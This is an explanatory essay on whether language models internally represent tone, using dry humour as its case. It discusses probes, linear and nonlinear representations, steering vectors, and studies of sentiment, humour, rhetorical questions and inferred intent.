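# Do language models represent tone internally? The case of dry humour

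## What the claim says and what a region for tone would be

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text in a document. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. They might represent tone, which is the attitude a text conveys towards its subject or reader, such as restrained, playful or sarcastic. People who work with these models sometimes say that a model has a "dry humour" region in its latent space, and that it "knows what it is getting into" when it adopts a tone. Latent space here means the space of all the lists of numbers the model could hold at a given stage of its computation.

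Dry humour is joking in a flat, serious or understated manner, with little surface sign that it is a joke. If somebody asks a chatbot whether it is safe to leave a laptop out in the rain, a plain reply would be "No. Water can short the circuits and ruin the battery, so bring it indoors." A dry reply would be "The rain will be fine." Both mean no, but the dry reply has no exclamation mark, pun or jokey word. Dry humour is therefore a difficult test case, because a method that only detects jokey vocabulary will miss it.

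### Five readings of the claim

Researchers use the same spatial vocabulary. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character in which chatbots answer, raises the possibility that this character corresponds to a "direction or region of activation space" (an activation is one of those lists of numbers). But "has a region" and "knows" are loose expressions, and between them they can mean at least five things:

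- *Readable*: an outside observer could tell the tone of the text from the numbers alone.
- *Used*: the model's own later steps depend on that information, so that altering it alters what the model writes.
- *Settled in advance*: numbers that exist before the first word of the reply already fix its tone, or at least strongly favour one.
- *Informative about consequences*: the same numbers also indicate what else will come with the tone, such as shorter answers or fewer reassurances.
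- *Reportable*: the model can describe its tone correctly when someone asks, and the description draws on its internal state and not only on the text it has already produced.

The most common mistake is to show that tone can be read from a model's internal numbers and conclude that the model uses it. A mechanic can estimate a car's age from its rust, but the engine doesn't use the rust. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found a similar gap for a related property, the intention behind a message. For example, someone who shares a finished project may want recognition, but the model critiques the code. Kwon trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal numbers, to tell whether a sender wanted recognition or evaluation. The probe succeeded on all six models, from four families, but by default three of them failed to act on the intention it could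 read.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the *formation* of a representation from its *use*, and complain that researchers often conflate the two. Evidence of formation would justify saying that tone is readable. Saying that a model "knows what it is getting into" would require much more evidence, showing that the tone is settled in advance and that the state that settles it is informative about consequences. Even with that evidence, "knows" would be somewhat too strong.

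### What the model holds while it writes

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta that many interpretability studies use, has 32 layers and a $d$ of 4,096. The list that the model holds for token $i$ after layer $l$ is a hidden state, $h_{i,l}$, and "activation" is another name for it. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was there:

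$$h_{i,l} = h_{i,l-1} + \text{update}_l(h_{1,l-1},\dots,h_{i,l-1})$$

This running hidden state is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The update for a token uses only the hidden states of that token and earlier ones, so $h_{i,l}$ can reflect everything in the text up to token $i$ but nothing after it.

After the last layer the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

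$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final hidden state for the text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the stored vector for a candidate token $y$. The product in the brackets multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A larger sum gives a likelier token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

On the "settled in advance" reading, we can therefore say where to look for the tone. When the user's question about the laptop ends, the model has one hidden state per layer for every token so far, and anything internal that favours a dry reply over a plain one must be in those states or in how the layers go on to process them. Once the model has produced the first word of the reply, it can also pick up the tone from its own output.

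Tone is closely related to register, style, persona and sentiment. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal or casual. Style is a writer's lasting habits of wording and sentence structure, and a persona is the character a model writes as, including its traits and manner. Sentiment is narrower than tone and covers only whether the text is for or against its subject. These can all vary separately. Both a judge writing formally and a teenager writing casually can be dry, and "The rain will be fine" uses a favourable word to deliver bad news. An experiment that finds a direction for informality is therefore evidence about register, and applying the result to dry humour requires a further argument.

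### Why prediction might call for a tone variable

Developers train language models to predict the next token in text that nobody has labelled "dry". We can still expect a model to represent tone, because authors leave traces in what they write, and a model that picks up those traces predicts better. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* illustrates this with three unfinished passages: a review of a moisturiser, a slangy post about the *Lord of the Rings* films, and an email moving a board meeting. Anyone who had to finish them would imagine a different writer for each, including that writer's register, and continue accordingly.

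With made-up numbers, suppose that one author in ten is dry, and that a certain opening sentence is eight times as common among dry authors as among plain ones. After that sentence the chance that the author is dry has risen from 10% to 47%. If dry authors go on to an understatement 30% of the time and plain authors 2% of the time, the chance that an understatement comes next has gone from about 5% to about 15%. In general, with $z$ for the type of author,

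$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_z p(z \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{next} \mid z, \text{context})$$

and a model whose predictions do not shift in this way will do worse in training than one whose predictions do.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the argument on an artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than today's models) on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A linear classifier that read the network's hidden state at the fifth token then identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state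 from A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So a network trained only on prediction encoded the author's type in its hidden state and used that information to generate text.

The same essay describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues that used real text. They trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single number in the network's hidden state predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When they fixed that number at an extreme value, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment.

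It is less clear how far this carries over to dry humour. Andreas models authors as having beliefs, desires and intentions, and mentions emotion only as one of the complications left out. The argument also gives only limited support to the "settled in advance" part of the claim. Andreas points out that a model that samples text does not start out committed to any particular author. Information about the speaker builds up at random as the model produces each token. If so, a reply could become dry by its second sentence even if nothing at the start indicated that it would.

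Unlike such models, chatbots have had further training to answer as one character, the Assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters and writing styles, and that the later stage refines one of those characters, including its sense of humour. They say they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is right, some of a chatbot's tone is in place before any conversation starts.

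The rival account explains tone without characters. The model computes a distribution over the next token from the tokens before it, and dry words follow dry words because they did so in the training text. On this view, the model has no separate variable for tone. *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025) calls the models "kernel-smoother functions", which predict by averaging what happened in similar past cases and giving the closest cases the most weight. ADD / XOR / ROL's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025) describes a model as just matrix multiplication with some nonlinear steps in between, though the blogger accepts as fair someone's reply that a brain is just proteins and currents.

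Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, accepts that such descriptions are partly true but objects to their unstated assumptions, such as that a model can only recite and never generalise. A model would compute a dryness score, if it had one, by matrix multiplication, so calling the model matrix multiplication is not evidence against a tone variable. Calling it a smoother doesn't rule one out either, because a smoother needs a measure of similarity. The wording of "The rain will be fine" is closest to that of weather forecasts. If the model instead treats the sentence as similar to other deadpan answers, its similarity measure responds to tone, which is most of what the author-inference argument requires.

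The rival account is correct, however, that the formula with $z$ holds for any predictor that gets the probabilities right, including a giant table with an entry for every context and no $z$. Good dry prose from a model therefore doesn't prove that it has an internal tone variable. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's hidden states, and preferably change them.

### Directions, subspaces and regions

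The simplest geometric form that tone could take is a direction: a vector $v$ in latent space such that the score $v \cdot h$ rises as the text gets drier. A subspace combines a few directions,

$$S = \{a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k\}$$

with $k$ small compared with $d$ and the $a$'s free to take any value. A region, unlike either, has a boundary. The simplest is a ball around a centre $\mu$,

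$$R = \{h : \lVert h - \mu \rVert \le r\}$$

where $\mu$ might be the average hidden state of dry texts. For the word to mean much, the hidden states of dry texts should gather inside and those of other texts should mostly stay out.

People use "direction" and "region" interchangeably, but the two imply different results. If dryness is a direction, moving a hidden state further along it should keep making the text drier, until the change is so large that the model's output breaks down. If dryness is a region, the text should get drier as the hidden state moves into it, then less dry as it moves out the other side.

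Most research has bet on directions. The linear representation hypothesis, in the wording that Elhage and colleagues made popular in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A common way of writing it is

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i v_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of property $i$ in the text (zero for most properties most of the time) and $v_i$ is its direction. Whether the properties that researchers extract this way are real units of the model's computation is in dispute. In its strong version the hypothesis covers all features a network uses, and known counterexamples refute it. The weak version covers only some, and Lee and colleagues point out that nothing can refute that, since any counterexample may simply not be among the "some".

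Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of this kind should name a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of texts. The feature is then linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ exist for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\left(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

In other words, a linear rule applied to the hidden state $h(x)$ matches the correct label $y(x)$ with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ over the texts $\mathcal{D}$. The claim "Language models have a dry humour direction" is too vague to refute. A refutable version would be "At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear rule separates these thousand dry replies from these thousand others with under 10% error".

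Whether a probe succeeds can depend on the choice of label. The survey describes a network that Nanda and colleagues studied, trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The network did represent the stones linearly, but by whose they were rather than by colour. A probe for "dry" could fail for the same reason if the model's own variable is closer to, say, "less emphatic than the occasion calls for".

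That covers reading. For use, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* repeats a condition from earlier work by Park and colleagues: adding a multiple of the direction $\bar\ell_m$ to the hidden state $\ell$ should make the attribute $m$ more likely,

$$\Pr(m = 1 \mid \ell + \alpha \bar\ell_m) > \Pr(m = 1 \mid \ell)$$

for positive $\alpha$. Park and colleagues also want attributes that can vary independently of $m$ to stay as they were. A vector that made replies drier and also turned them into French would fail.

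*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also stresses that the vector that detects a property can differ from the one that adds it to the hidden state. Suppose that joking adds $(1,0)$ to a two-number hidden state and restraint adds $(1,1)$. The vector $(1,0)$ is a poor detector of joking, since a restrained text with no joke in it also scores 1. The vector $(1,-1)$ is a better detector because it gives 1 for joking and 0 for restraint. So a researcher who trains a good probe for dryness and then adds the probe's vector to the hidden states may get a weak or strange effect even though the model represents dryness.

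Language models may represent concepts linearly partly because the output step scores each token by the dot product of two vectors. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) sets up a simplified model of language in which hidden concepts generate the text, and proves that learning to predict the next token then produces linear representations of those concepts. Lee and colleagues note that this guarantee covers only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and they list this mismatch as an open problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

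### The sentiment direction

An early and unusually thorough case is sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, worked with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that are small by present standards. They filled a template ("I thought this movie was…") with favourable or hostile adjectives and verbs, and recorded the hidden states at the adjectives. Their simplest way of finding a direction was the difference of means, the average over positive texts $P$ minus the average over negative texts $N$:

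$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h_n$$

They tried four other methods, and all five gave similar vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was 0.99 between the difference of means and the direction of a trained probe, and the lowest for any pair of methods was 0.73. For a random vector, it was at most 0.02.

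To test whether the model uses the direction $v$, the researchers took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment, ran the model on one, and replaced the component of its hidden state along $v$ with the component from the other. In Pythia-1.4b, the difference-of-means direction reversed the prediction in 82% of the template cases but only 17% of real one-sentence film reviews. A direction found by searching for the one that best reverses predictions succeeded in every template case and in 53.5% of the reviews. Random directions almost never reversed the prediction.

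They also erased the direction by removing that component from the hidden states. In Pythia-2.8b, on reviews the model had originally classified correctly, erasing it at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Erasing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Erasing the sentiment direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the total loss. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model had stored the sentiment of the preceding phrase there and used it later, so anyone looking for tone should probably not look only at the funny words.

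This is good evidence that sentiment is readable and used in those models, but weaker evidence that it is a single direction. The 17% for the simplest method on natural text is low, and Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction might split into more specific ones, or might be just the main component that several sentiment tasks share. They also found a direction $x$ for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. If $y$ is the sentiment direction, then $x+y$ serves as a "positive" direction and $x-y$ as a "negative" one, so the results fit equally well with one two-ended scale or two separate ones. Dryness could likewise be the opposite end of a scale from effusiveness, or a separate quality.

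*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the described event fixed, varies the sentiment and how the text expresses it, and tests whether the internal difference between positive and negative changes with how the sentiment is expressed. This is close to testing whether models represent sentiment and tone separately.

### Curves and clusters

Some properties do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and so do the months. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position. Interventions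 showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rely on the circles for sums such as "two days after Monday". Other studies in Lee and colleagues' table report spirals for numbers and concentric shells for a token's position in a sequence.

If the days form a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday may mean something too, perhaps Monday evening. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, chiefly with Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the hidden states for each day, drew a smooth curve through the seven averages, and moved the model's early hidden states along it at constant speed. Later layers and the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Time of day shifted the states by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a state along the circle barely altered the hour the model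 predicted for a train, but moving it off the circle altered the prediction by one or two hours.

So the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring. Evidence for regions in general would look much like this. Hidden states from ordinary text would gather in certain places, small pushes there would change little downstream, and the space in between would stay mostly empty. For tone, this means that the midpoint of a straight line from the average plain reply to the average dry one may be "slightly dry", but it may equally be a state that no real text produces. The analogy is limited because tones lack a fixed set of names like those of the seven days. Gupta and colleagues found that leaving the weekday words out of their output measure weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

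### A worked example: is dry humour more than joking plus restraint?

Suppose dry replies do gather in one place. Dry humour has two obvious ingredients, a joke and a restrained delivery, and a model might represent each of them without having anything for the combination. Four kinds of text separate the possibilities. Imagine a model whose hidden states have only three numbers, with these averages:

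| Kind of text | Nothing beyond the ingredients | Something extra |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Overt joke | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Restrained and serious | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Dry humour | (4, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 2) |

The interaction contrast is what remains of the dry average after the separate effects of joking and of restraint are gone:

$$c = \mu_{\text{dry}} - \mu_{\text{overt}} - \mu_{\text{restrained}} + \mu_{\text{plain}}$$

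The plain average goes back in because each of the two subtractions takes it away once. Thanks to that, a shift common to all four kinds of text, such as one due to their all being chatbot replies, cancels out. With a dry average of $(4,3,0)$ the contrast is

$$(4,3,0) - (4,0,0) - (0,3,0) + (0,0,0) = (0,0,0)$$

and dry humour, as far as the averages go, is joking plus restraint. With $(3,3,2)$ the contrast is

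$$(3,3,2) - (4,0,0) - (0,3,0) + (0,0,0) = (-1,0,2)$$

The $-1$ lies along the joking direction and may only mean that dry jokes are milder than overt ones. The 2 lies along a direction in which joking and restraint both have zero component, so it is specific to dry humour.

Under the earlier definitions, there could be a dry humour region even if the contrast is zero, because dry replies could still cluster tightly around $(4,3,0)$, far from the other three averages. A linear probe would find the region by adding the first two numbers, since dry texts average 7 and no other kind averages more than 4. The difference of means between dry and plain texts, $(4,3,0)$, might even work for steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model writes. All of this could be true of a model that has no representation of dryness beyond those it has for jokes and for restraint.

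With a limited number of real texts, $c$ is never exactly zero, and if the dry examples happen to be shorter than the rest, part of $c$ will reflect length. Averaging can also hide differences among the dry texts. If half of them are understatements with states near $(4,3,2)$ and the other half are mock-solemn pronouncements with states near $(4,3,-2)$, the average is $(4,3,0)$ and the contrast is zero, even though each half has a nonzero third component.

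## Reading tone from hidden states with probes

In a real model, averages like those in the table would be lists of thousands of numbers, and nobody could tell by eye whether dry texts differ from other texts. Researchers usually find out by training a probe on texts that people have labelled. Probes are the easiest way to get evidence for the first of the five readings, that tone is readable, but their results are also easy to misinterpret.

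### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose we have 400 chatbot replies and people have marked half of them as dry. We run the model over each reply, along with the question before it, and save the hidden states. We can then use the hidden state of the reply's last token, a common choice because it can reflect everything before it, or average the hidden states of all tokens. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*. Averaging made the results less stable without improving accuracy, so they kept the last token.

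We also have to choose which layer to probe. Nobody knows beforehand where tone would be clearest, so researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer and compare them.

The most common probe is logistic regression, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{dry} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The list of weights $w$ has one entry for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is an offset. In the toy model where dry humour was only joking plus restraint, the weights $w = (1,1,0)$ with $b = -5.5$ would give the dry average a probability of 0.82. The overt joke would get 0.18, the restrained text 0.08 and the plain text 0.004. A computer finds the weights by adjusting them step by step to make

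$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $y_i$ is the label that people gave text $i$. The first term is large when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct labels. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less prone to latch on to accidents of the sample.

The alternative to logistic regression is the difference of means, which Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. A text counts as dry if it scores above a threshold. This method is cruder because, unlike logistic regression, it can't give a low weight to a number in the hidden state that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to dryness.

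Finally, we score texts that the probe has not seen. Accuracy is the share of these texts it labels correctly. Many papers report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dry text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen plain one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Why accuracy alone proves little

Suppose we train a probe on 300 texts, using hidden states with 4,096 numbers each, and it labels all 300 correctly. That sounds impressive, but write $y_i = 1$ for dry and $y_i = -1$ for plain, and look for weights that satisfy

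$$w \cdot h_i = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 300$$

This is a system of 300 equations with 4,096 unknowns, so it has a solution for any choice of labels, as long as no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. Even if we labelled the texts by tossing a coin, we could find weights that get every one right. The perfect score comes from having more dimensions than texts, so it is not evidence that the hidden states represent dryness.

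On new texts the coin-toss probe's accuracy would drop to about 50%, which is why only held-out scores count. Held-out scores can still mislead if someone tries 32 layers and reports the best one. On 100 new texts, a guessing probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best of 32 independent guessing probes would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on one set of texts and reporting the accuracy on another avoids it.

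A bigger problem is that the dry texts may differ from the plain ones in something other than dryness. If most of the dry replies are about the weather and most of the plain ones about software, a probe that detects only the topic will do very well on randomly held-out texts. Researchers deal with this by holding out whole groups, for example by training on nine topics and testing on a tenth, or doing the same with authors or phrasings.

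Another control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Doing this several times shows what accuracy to expect by chance, which can be well above 50% when the sample is small. Shuffling can't detect the weather problem, though, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the weather.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) address the worry that probes memorise. Their examples are grammatical, such as telling nouns from verbs. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 93%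 on the control would be good at memorising, so its score would not be much evidence about grammar. Tone belongs to a whole text rather than a word, so a control task for dry humour might give random labels to opening phrases that recur in both the training and the test texts.

The most important control for dry humour is probably a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that receives only the counts of the words in each text, without their order or any hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting only vocabulary. Overt jokes would probably be easy for the baseline to classify, and "The rain will be fine" would probably be hard. But word counts don't show that "flaws" and "weaknesses" mean nearly the same thing, whereas a language model's hidden states encode this from the earliest layers. A probe can therefore outperform the baseline by detecting synonyms rather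 than tone.

### Humour in four older models

In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, an early direct study of humour, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) trained probes for truthfulness, appropriateness, humour, creativity and quality. They used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, each in a base version, which continues text, and a version trained further as an assistant. The humour data came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chat conversations in which people had rated the replies. They kept the replies with the most extreme ratings, 512 samples per concept, half with the property and half without. They trained the probes on three quarters of these samples and tested them on the remaining 128.

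From each sample they took the hidden states of the first 16 tokens of the reply and gave all 16 the label of the whole reply. This yields 6,144 training states for each concept, but they come from just 384 replies and are far from independent. The probe also gets no hidden states from the end of a longer joke. If the punchline comes at the fortieth token, the probe can use only the build-up or the user's request.

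Besides logistic regression and the difference of means, they tried a probe based on principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variation in the differences between random pairs of samples. Logistic regression was generally the most accurate of the three on the test data, though it also overfitted most. The accuracies they give in the text, about 90% in the Llama assistant and 85% in the Mistral assistant, are for appropriateness. For humour they plot the accuracies and conclude only that the assistant versions detect it about as well as the base versions. Further training had made truthfulness, appropriateness and quality easier to detect, but the detectability of humour and creativity was largely unchanged, presumably because developers were not training for them.

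It is unclear what these humour probes detect. Von Rütte and colleagues print the 16 samples with the most extreme humour ratings. The humorous ones include a requested joke about two zebras, another about a mathematical theorem, and the riddle about when a door is not a door. The serious ones include answers about machine learning, labour economics and the software tool Docker. Topic and type of request therefore correlate with the label, so a probe that had only learned to detect that the user asked for a joke would also do well on the test samples. One of the humorous samples is dry: a user asks for a summary of *Treasure Island* and the reply is "Kermit and Tim Curry had a sword fight", which is a fair account of the Muppet film. But the probe learned from all the humorous samples together, and its score does not distinguish deadpan humour from puns.

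The researchers also used the probes' vectors for steering. They added a multiple of the humour vector to the hidden states at the 8, 16, 24 or 32 layers where the probe was most accurate, rescaled each hidden state to its original length, and had the model answer 64 prompts. The base version of Mistral judged whether each reply was humorous, using the 16 samples above as a guide. On the 512 most extreme samples, its judgements matched the human ratings 92.4% of the time. In Llama-2-chat, the judged probability of humour ranged from 0.26 with the strongest steering away from humour to 0.84 with the strongest steering towards it. These figures cover only steering that kept perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary good text, below 10. For the Mistral assistant, the range was 0.21 to 0.83, and the probability changed less in the two base models.

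That is a large effect, but the humour it produced is far from dry. When asked "How are you doing?", the steered Llama-2-chat described itself as a chatbot having just another day and added winks and giggles between asterisks. When a user wanted to draw a line with a piece of design software, the steered model promised good news and bad news, then said the software had no built-in feature for lines, although the unsteered reply had correctly named one. (The German word *Unterscheidung* keeps appearing even in the unsteered samples, so something was probably wrong with the set-up.) This vector seems to represent conspicuous cheerfulness. A vector for dry humour would have to increase the humour while reducing most of what this one adds.

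The most useful finding is that more accurate probes clearly steered better only for truthfulness. Von Rütte and colleagues scored each vector by dividing the change in the judged probability by the relative rise in perplexity, so a vector scores badly if it works only by ruining the text. For humour, the difference of means steered best in three of the four models, although logistic regression was generally the better detector. We would expect this if the vector that detects a property can differ from the one that adds it, as in the earlier example of joking and restraint. The score also depended heavily on the number of layers steered. With the logistic humour vector in Llama-2-chat, it was 0.35 at 24 layers, 0.18 at 16 and 0.05 at all 32.

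A vector's label can be badly misleading, as with "appropriateness", which meant helping with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. The probe detected appropriateness with high accuracy, but steering along its vector made the models comply more or refuse more across both kinds of request, without making them any better at telling the two apart. A vector labelled "dry humour" could similarly turn out to control brevity.

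Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, so these effects could be quite different in size in a current chatbot. The later probe studies below test newer, mostly larger models with much stricter controls, but they measure rhetorical questions and communicative intent rather than humour.

### Rhetorical questions, and why transfer is weaker evidence than it looks

If a probe trained on dry emails could also pick out dry film reviews, that would not show that the model has one direction for dryness. Yao and colleagues show why in their work on rhetorical questions. A rhetorical question, like a dry remark, is not meant literally, and it often looks exactly like a sincere question.

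The researchers used two collections of questions that people had labelled as rhetorical or as seeking information. One has 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it. The other has 971 questions from Reddit, each inside a paragraph of a longer comment. Before training the probes, they compressed each hidden state to 64 numbers, which makes overfitting much harder. Probes trained and tested on the same collection reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. When trained on one collection and tested on the other, they still reached around 0.7 to 0.8.

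The researchers then compared how the transferred probe and the one trained on the target dataset ranked the same questions from most to least rhetorical. They measured the overlap between the top 20% of each ranking with the Jaccard index, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was often below 0.2. For the Reddit test set of 484 questions, each list has about 97 entries, so an index of 0.2 means they share about 32. Two random lists would share about 19, for an index of 0.11. So although both probes separated rhetorical from sincere questions fairly well, they ranked rather different questions as the most rhetorical. The cosine similarity of their directions was typically between 0.2 and 0.4.

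It may seem odd that such different directions could both work, but a little geometry shows that it is to be expected. Suppose that the hidden states in each class scatter around their average in a bell curve, equally in every direction, and that along the best direction the two averages are $\delta$ standard deviations apart. A probe whose direction has cosine similarity $c$ with the best one picks up only $c\,\delta$ of that separation, and its AUROC is

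$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If the best direction ($c = 1$) achieves 0.9, then $\delta$ is about 1.8. With $c = 0.4$ the formula gives 0.70. Real hidden states do not scatter equally in every direction, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that two directions 66 degrees apart can produce transfer at the lower end of what Yao and colleagues found. Successful transfer requires some overlap between the directions, and it doesn't take much.

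The researchers ranked the Reddit questions in Qwen3-32B with a difference-of-means direction from each collection, and the top-ranked examples suggest what each direction responds to. The Reddit direction gave high ranks to long arguments that use questions to connect their reasoning, such as a passage on human vanity in which the writer asks "Who but us cares?" and then answers. The Twitter direction gave high ranks to short retorts. Its top-ranked example was a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a throwaway joke about drinking. The Reddit direction ranked the same example 230th. The Twitter direction's second-ranked example was phrased like a challenge but was a sincere request for clarification, according to the human label. The top 1% of questions by the Reddit direction averaged 189 tokens, against 126 for the Twitter direction.

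Agreement was higher for the least rhetorical questions. Their lists had an index of 0.3 to 0.4, so sincere questions resemble one another more than rhetorical ones do. Dry humour could easily have the same structure, with plain replies clustered together and understatement, mock solemnity and deadpan absurdity each lying in a different direction from them. A general "dry" probe might then transfer fairly well from one kind of text to another even if there were no single dry humour region.

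Yao and colleagues also steered Qwen3-32B with the difference-of-means vector from Twitter, and a judge model rated its follow-up questions as more rhetorical when the steering was stronger. This suggests that the vector can influence the model's output as well as detect rhetorical questions, but other, overlapping vectors could have the same effect.

### Same words, different meaning

The strictest way to prevent a probe from reading vocabulary is to keep the words the same and vary only what the speaker means by them. Kwon did this for the intention behind a message, using pairs of messages with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one version, an earlier clause shows that the sender is proud and wants recognition. In the other, it shows that the sender wants to hear about the flaws. There are 60 objects like the birdhouse and eight wordings of each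 intention. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model would reply, and is always tested on a wording that was not in its training data.

A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.48 on these unseen wordings, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24, while the best result with shuffled labels was 0.61. When Kwon deliberately let the wordings reveal the answer, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer. The gradual rise in the proper test therefore suggests that the model computes the intention over many layers instead of detecting it from one telling word. The same probe reached 0.99 in base versions of two of the models, so models seem to acquire this information in their first stage of training.

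Two further controls test rival explanations. In the original messages, only the people who wanted criticism gave an instruction ("be blunt"), so the probe might have been detecting the presence of an instruction. When both groups gave one, the probe still scored 0.90 to 1.00 across four models, against 0.69 for the bag of words. In another version, nobody states a preference, and the reader has to infer it from whether the object is a birthday present for the sender's mother or is going into a portfolio. There the probe scored 0.87 to 0.95 across six models, and the bag of words 0.65. A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages only and tested it on neutral ones. Its accuracy fell to between 0.63 and 0.83, so some of what the probe detects in these situations is probably warmth, or at least depends on it.

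These controls make the result much more convincing than those from the humour probes. The main weakness is the small variety of texts. The main test has 120 messages, but messages with the same wording are nearly identical, so the perfect score is in effect based on eight pairs of wordings by one author. The property is also easier to detect than dryness, since the sender in the main test explicitly says what kind of response they want. When Kwon tried steering, the difference of means at the layer with the best probe did not work, but a logistic-regression vector from a later layer did. For humour, the difference of means mostly steered better, so neither method reliably finds a usable vector.

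"The rain will be fine" would suit this design. It is a dry reply to someone who wants to leave a laptop outdoors and a sincere one to someone worried about a lawn. If a probe could distinguish the two uses at the final full stop, across many such sentences and situations, the reply's vocabulary could not explain its success.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close to this with sarcasm in *Emo-H2A*, while building a robot whose face follows a language model's hidden states as it talks. They wrote 200 triplets based on a public sarcasm dataset. Each item in a triplet is a sentence of context followed by a quotation. In the sarcastic version, something bad has happened and the speaker says something positive. In the sincere version, something good has happened and the speaker says exactly the same thing. The third version pairs the bad event with a literally negative remark.

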